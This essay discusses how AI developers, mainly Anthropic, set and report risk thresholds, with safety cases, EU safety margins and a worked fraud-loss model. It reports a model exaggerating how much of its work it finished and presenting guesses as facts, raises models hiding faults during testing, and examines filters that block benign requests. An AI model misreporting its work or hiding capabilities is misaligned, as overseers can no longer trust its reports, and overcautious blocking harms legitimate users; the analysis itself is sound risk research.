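For known weapons, the company treats a model as dangerous unless it is shown to be safe. It says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed the threshold for this risk, but it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they had, and it gives Mythos 5.1 the same protections. The test results make this an easy choice. For example, the model scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221.

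For automated research, Anthropic puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous. A model crosses the risk threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic concluded that neither had happened, partly because it had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It admits that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

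The evidence against full replacement is stronger. In heavy use by Anthropic's staff, Mythos 5.1 still presented guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of its work it had finished. Anthropic expects any model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85% on a test of finding the causes of real engineering problems. Mythos 5.1 scored below Claude Opus 5, possibly because it tended to cut its investigations short, which would make its score an underestimate. METR tested the model for ten working days and thought it was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also checked the upper end of the model's abilities using a source it could not disclose.

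A test of manipulation falls between these cases. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. Both criticisms are fair, but in biology an inconclusive result was enough for precautionary protections in 2025. A reader can't tell from the word "inconclusive" which way the company leans on manipulation.

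#### The judgment about new kinds of weapon

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In exercises with specialists, the model produced over-optimistic plans, made mistakes that only experts would catch and rarely produced original ideas. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models equal to a world-leading specialist.

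Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the decision. Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates work with AI specialists to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Some were experts in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. The experts did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This suggests that the model was closer to the threshold than the list of weaknesses implies. It does not show that the model had crossed it, because the comparison involved only five teams and its specialists were much less scarce than the world-leading ones in the threshold.

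The specialists had also mostly tested a helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspected that this version had somewhat worse weaknesses than the released one. That would make the released model look less capable than it is, and Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

An outside review of the published evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but criticised how much the decision depended on a few people's opinions. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero. The review also questioned an automated test of RNA sequence design that limited the model to one million tokens, since AISI has found that scores on some hard tasks keep rising well beyond that. And it objected that Anthropic had invited METR to assess automated research but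 had reported no independent assessment of biological risks.

Anthropic responded to its own doubts by separating the estimate from the decision. It kept its best estimate that the model had not crossed the threshold, but restricted access to some advanced biology anyway. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted chemical regulators to do something similar.

The table sets out the kind of figure behind the main judgments of 2026. None of them is an upper bound.

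| Month | Judgment | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | Automated research: very low risk | Unstated |
| April | Known weapons: very low but not negligible risk | Unstated, after a protective view of the model's ability |
| April | New kinds of weapon: low risk | Apparently a best estimate, with "substantial uncertainty" |
| April | Misalignment: very low risk, but rising | Apparently a best estimate |
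| August | Misalignment: low risk | Raised for uncertainty by an unstated amount |
| September | Known weapons: model treated as able to help | Protective assumption |
| September | New kinds of weapon: threshold not crossed | Best estimate, with extra safeguards |
| September | Automated research: threshold not crossed | Best estimate that depends on observed progress |

Anthropic released its next models on 9 November. As before, the general version has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations can apply for the less restricted one, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The judgment about automated research remained in dispute, and Mowshowitz discussed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

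### Putting the caution into an explicit argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. Engineers have long written safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Clymer and colleagues wrote their 2025 example to show what one might look like for an AI model's safeguards against misuse.

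Their imaginary developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. It first hires people to act as attackers and measures how much effort they need to get dangerous help. It then puts that figure into an "uplift model", which estimates how many real attackers would give up at that level of effort and how much harm the others might do with the assistant's help. It repeats the measurement after release so it can respond if the safeguards weaken.

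The claim that the risk is low depends on the uplift model not understating the harm, and that depends on the hired attackers being at least as skilled and persistent as real ones. If they are less skilled, the developer will overestimate the effort an attack takes, and pessimistic figures elsewhere may not make up for it. Each supporting claim therefore has to be conservative in the protective sense.

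This makes it much easier to see where people disagree than a rating of "low" does. A critic who thinks the developer has assumed too few attackers can change that number and see whether the conclusion still holds. But cautious assumptions at every step compound, as they do in estimates of chemical risk, and could make a tolerable risk look large enough to stop the release.

Clymer and colleagues warn about "crying wolf" because the developer they describe relies on the risk estimate as an alarm after release, and staff would soon stop responding to frequent false alarms. A developer could avoid this by using central estimates for the alarm and building the safety margin into the level of risk that triggers a response. That level is also easier to adjust if false alarms become common.

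### The cost to legitimate users

Precautionary safeguards mostly affect people who mean no harm, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask about the same virus. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and that the filters will continue to block some benign requests "out of an abundance of caution". Its extra biology restrictions also cover research with peaceful uses.

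Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how many more legitimate requests it blocks for each extra dangerous one it stops, and on how much harm the dangerous requests could do. Suppose users make a million legitimate biology requests and 100 dangerous ones. One filter stops 95 of the dangerous requests but blocks 10,000 legitimate ones, and a stricter filter stops 99 but blocks 30,000. The stricter filter blocks 5,000 more legitimate requests for every extra dangerous one it stops. Most people would accept that if each dangerous request had even a small chance of leading to an epidemic, but probably not if the danger were a minor computer crime.

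The developer can also reduce the burden on legitimate users without changing its estimate. Anthropic lets biologists and security researchers apply for versions with fewer restrictions, and it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which its predecessor could not do for ordinary users. Verification works best for established institutions. Students and researchers at small laboratories may find it harder to qualify and so be left with the more restricted versions.

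### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to caution in their risk decisions. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a signatory must decide whether each *systemic risk*, such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that decision. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

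The Code requires the margin to suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty, but it sets no figure. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because someone builds better tools for it. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and similar assessments may have been inaccurate before. And the safeguards may fail, or someone may get around them.

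This is protective conservatism, but it applies to the decision, so the developer can still report its best estimate. The margin is hard to check when the estimate is a word. For example, if a company rates a risk as low and accepts any risk up to low, an outsider cannot tell whether any margin is left. A company that took the second kind of uncertainty seriously would also have to look at its own record, and Anthropic's now includes three ratings that it raised within six months.

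## Options for estimating frontier model risk

A developer that replaced a "low" risk rating with a number could base it only on abilities that testers have seen, or on the worst case that nobody has ruled out. It could also report an expected value, or publish a full distribution and let the decision-maker choose how cautious to be.

### One fraud estimate, four answers

An invented example shows how far apart these policies can be. Criminals use an AI model to imitate executives on video calls and persuade companies to transfer money. Analysts want to estimate the yearly losses from three uncertain inputs, each with a lognormal distribution:

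| Input | Median | Geometric standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 2 | 313 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3 | 6.1% |
| Loss per success | $10 million | 3 | $61 million |

There is about a two-thirds chance that the true probability of success lies within one *geometric standard deviation* of the median, or between 0.33% and 3%. If the inputs are independent, their product has a median of $10 million, a mean of about $43 million and a 95th percentile of about $164 million. Testers have never seen the model carry out such a fraud from start to finish.

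| Policy | Estimated yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Only shown capability | $0 |
| Expected value | $43 million |
| Full distribution | Median $10 million, mean $43 million, 95th percentile $164 million |
| Worst not ruled out (every input at its 95th percentile) | $1.2 billion |

The last figure is near the 99.7th percentile, so there is roughly a 1 in 400 chance that it is too low.

Suppose banks could prevent 80% of the losses by phoning the executive back before every large transfer, at a cost of $25 million a year. Based on the mean, the calls would save $34 million, more than they cost. An official who believed the $0 estimate would reject the calls, and so would one who used the median, which implies savings of only $8 million. An official who believed the $1.2 billion estimate would pay up to about $930 million for them.

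### Crediting only what testers have seen

Anyone with the test records can check a lower bound based on what testers have seen a model do, and nobody can raise it just by imagining a new danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that a lower bound may be adequate for deciding which protections to work on first. For example, if testers have seen the model fake a voice convincingly, banks know that they should stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity.

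Counting untested steps as zero fails when analysts multiply the estimates for each step. If testers have seen the model complete nine steps of a fraud but have not tested the tenth, the estimated loss is $0, so the developer that tests least reports the least risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar objection to AI safety cases, which it says tend to call a model safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

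A zero also causes problems in estimates for crimes that do not happen yet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody attempts this today, the number of attacks without AI is zero, and multiplying it by the effect of AI assistance still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the number of future attacks directly.

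Counting only recorded harm can leave out most of the total, even for common crimes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide. The larger figure includes spending on defence, so the two are not directly comparable. Its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but even the low end is about six times the reported losses.

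An assessor can avoid the worst of this by writing "not demonstrated" instead of zero. That describes the test result accurately, but it leaves the banks without a number.

### Assuming the worst that nobody has ruled out

Navaie argues for this policy because nobody can test an AI model to the point of catastrophe, and the worst losses may be far larger than the average ones. A model may also hide its faults during a test, so even a clean result can be suspicious. Independent checks might ease this worry, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

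It is hard to decide when a possibility has been ruled out. The $1.2 billion estimate treats everything above each input's 95th percentile as ruled out. Using the 99th percentile instead raises the estimate for the same fraud to $8.3 billion, and using the 99.9th raises it to $76 billion. Capability tests rarely rule anything out completely, so a developer that followed the policy literally could hardly release any model.

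Other industries apply this kind of caution selectively. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reviews nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed guarantees against events society refuses to accept with probability estimates for everything else. AI developers would struggle to give such guarantees because they train their models instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how the models work. The paper therefore calls for more research into provably safe AI systems.

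### Reporting the average

The expected value, which Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals, gives the right answer about the phone calls because the savings are proportional to the losses. Expected values are also easy to combine. The expected loss from ten kinds of fraud is the sum of the ten expected losses, whereas adding ten 95th percentiles usually gives a total that is far too high.

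Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for comparing developers' misuse thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on added harm, while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do, so the same model might cross one and not the other. For each type of attack, they multiply the same three inputs as in the fraud example, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They also multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public service, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download. Their cyber figures are illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

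As with chemical risks, rare outcomes dominate the mean, with more than half of the $43 million coming from the worst 5% of the distribution. If the geometric standard deviation for the loss per success were 5 instead of 3, the median would still be $10 million but the mean would double to $85 million. Few analysts could say confidently which spread was right.

The average also doesn't distinguish a manageable loss from a catastrophic one. Insurers could easily absorb a guaranteed loss of $43 million a year. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $43 billion has the same average, but it might bankrupt them. If the harm were an epidemic instead of a fraud, no number of years without one would make up for it.

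### Publishing the whole distribution

With the full distribution, different people can answer different questions. The banks can use the mean to decide about the phone calls, and an insurer can use the 95th percentile to decide how much money to keep in reserve. A government worried about losses above $1 billion can see that the chance is about 1 in 300:

| Yearly loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below $1 million | 8.8% |
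| $1 million to $10 million | 41.2% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 41.2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 8.5% |
| Above $1 billion | 0.3% |

SaferAI designed the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to support statements such as "there is an X% probability of more than Y amount of damage."

The main objection is that the table looks like a measurement but is mostly opinion. For example, it assumes that the three inputs are independent, but a more capable model might attract more criminals, succeed more often and steal more each time. If each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5 (on the logarithmic scale), the mean would rise from $43 million to $166 million and the 95th percentile from $164 million to $495 million, with every row of the input table unchanged. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely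 justified. They explain that modellers do it because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

A distribution also leaves room for manipulation. Someone who sees the results before choosing a percentile can pick one that supports the decision they already wanted, so the decision-maker should choose the percentile before the analysts report their results.

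### What AI risk models can do so far

SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

For one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert estimated ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates, and revised them after a group discussion. This took too long to repeat for the other eight risk models, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts instead.

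The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had said that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause for the drop. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Narrowing a range with a long upper tail lowers its mean, so an overconfident expert can unintentionally make a risk look smaller. In the fraud example, reducing the geometric standard deviations from 3 to 1.5 would lower the mean from $43 million to $15 million, even with every median unchanged.

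The team could compare human estimates with the language model's only for attacks on small companies. The probabilities were similar, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human estimate. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think their models can help to set priorities.

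In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a wide band, often spanning a factor of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse does harm.

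When the evidence is this thin, giving bands is more honest than giving exact percentages, but estimators still have to choose how cautious to be. If each of the three probabilities has a tenfold band, the product of the top values is 1,000 times the product of the bottom values.

Experts at the workshop thought the field would need several models of each risk. Two models might produce very different estimates of yearly damage but the same result for which protection would help most, and that agreement would be useful in itself.

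### A tiered scheme

Each of the four policies suits some decisions but not others. A scheme borrowed from chemical and nuclear regulation could screen risks with protective assumptions and use full probability distributions for major decisions.

In the screening stage, the assessor sets every input at its 95th percentile. If the resulting fraud estimate of $1.2 billion is below the level that would justify any action, the analysis can stop. If it is above, the assessor builds the full distribution before anyone buys phone calls or delays a model. Compounded conservatism does little harm at this stage, because a risk that fails the screen only gets more analysis. For lognormal inputs, the assessor also doesn't need to estimate correlations for the screen, because the product of the inputs' 95th percentiles is never below the 95th percentile of their product.

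The scheme also needs published rules for when a developer may depart from a default. Finkel's criterion, a general scientific consensus, would be too slow for AI, because developers would have replaced the model before scientists agreed. A more practical rule might let a developer replace a default with its own measurement once an outside team had repeated the test with a stated amount of computing power. That measurement would expire when a stronger model came out. Workshop participants similarly wanted updates when new evidence appeared, such as a new kind of attack or the failure of a key assumption, as well as on a schedule.

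The default for an untested capability cannot be zero. One option is to assume the model is as good as a competent human criminal. If professional fraudsters succeed 3% of the time, the assessor would use 3% until somebody tested the model, and the simple product of the central figures would be $30 million instead of $0. That rate could still be too low for a model that outperforms people, but the default would give the developer a reason to test, much as a default for untested chemicals would give manufacturers one. Assessors would need a similar rule for scenarios nobody has listed. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

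Finally, assessors should state which way each assumption leans. SaferAI's cyber models show why, since their simplifications push the result in both directions:

| Simplification in SaferAI's models | Likely effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers get past all of the AI model's safeguards | Too high |
| Defenders do not improve their defences | Too high |
| Nine scenarios stand for all cyberattacks | Total too low |
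| Experts estimate an average year, which may leave out extreme losses | Too low |
| The number of attackers does not depend on their chance of success | Too low, if easier attacks attract more criminals |
| A language model stands in for experts in eight scenarios | Probably too low |

Calling the overall result "conservative" would tell a reader very little, partly because the word is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues use it both for the upper-bound assumptions that a safety threshold may require and for the low estimates that developers have a commercial interest in presenting.

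### Where AI differs from chemicals and reactors

Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to learn from, but they could measure how often individual pumps and valves failed and combine those rates to estimate the risk of an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide an AI model into such parts. They compare a model to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

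The history of nuclear power suggests that an AI risk model could reveal a neglected danger even if its totals were wrong. Experts disputed the probabilities in the first large study of reactor accidents, in 1975. But according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, minor events of this kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

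Analysts can check their estimates of some harms against recorded totals. If they expect about one successful fraud a year and banks report 30, they will soon know that they were wrong. But for a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the rule of three implies that it would take about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the chance was no higher. Researchers can test individual steps toward a catastrophe, for instance by measuring how much a model helps novice hackers, but no experiment can safely test the whole sequence.

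AI models also change much faster than chemicals do. A reference dose can remain useful for decades, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and SaferAI's expert surveys took weeks or months. SaferAI's experts have already judged how each test score changes the risk, so estimating a new model's risk requires only its score, at least until models complete every task in the test.

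Unlike chemicals, criminals adapt to precautions. Suppose a fraud has three possible methods, which succeed 1%, 1% and 4% of the time. An analyst who averages them will use 2%, but criminals who learn from experience will soon use the 4% method. If banks block that method, the criminals will look for another. Most current risk models describe a single moment and leave out this adaptation. Modellers could add it, but they would need many more uncertain inputs, so it may be better to keep the models simple and replace them often.

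Developers usually assess their own models and decide how much testing to do, so a gap in the evidence may be deliberate. If an untested ability counts as zero, the developer benefits from not testing for it. The case for protective defaults is therefore stronger in AI than in chemical regulation.

The scheme's structure seems to transfer to AI better than its numbers do. There is no reason to think a factor of 10 that suits differences between rats and people would also suit a gap in an AI test. For irreversible harms, even a careful probability distribution may rest on so little evidence that a decision-maker would do better to set a firm limit on access to the model.

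### Who should set the level of caution

Developers know their models best, but they do not bear all the costs of a mistake. Suppose underestimating the fraud losses is 19 times as bad for society as overestimating them. Society should then plan for the 95th percentile, or $164 million, under the percentile rule. If the developer pays the full cost of overestimating, through lost sales, but only a tenth of the cost of underestimating, its ratio is 1.9 to 1. It would then plan for about the 66th percentile, or $20 million, even if it assessed the evidence honestly. Making developers liable for more of the losses would narrow this gap, though no company could pay for the worst catastrophes.

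Outside assessors can check the distribution and look for missing scenarios, but they have no particular right to decide how much risk the public should accept. They may also depend on developers for work, and workshop participants warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

Governments should choose the level of caution, because the people who might be harmed can hold them to account. Touzet and colleagues outline a process in which regulators set a risk limit, developers model the risks, independent experts audit that modeling, and regulators compare the results with the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done something similar with its benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. For AI, California's SB 53 specifies the size of the harm by covering risks of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion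 in damage. Setting a level of caution also requires a maximum probability for that harm and a rule about how sure the assessor must be that the risk is below it.

Governments have weaknesses too. They work slowly, often lack technical staff, and can change their level of caution for political reasons, as the EPA's critics say it has with formaldehyde. An international body modelled on the IPCC could combine the work of several research groups, but workshop participants noted that governments had pressed the IPCC towards low estimates. Some also wanted an independent body to collect incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, because companies may hesitate to give them directly to a regulator.

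For now, developers make most of these choices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Even without new laws, a developer could publish its chosen percentile before testing a model, which would let outsiders check whether it kept to that choice.
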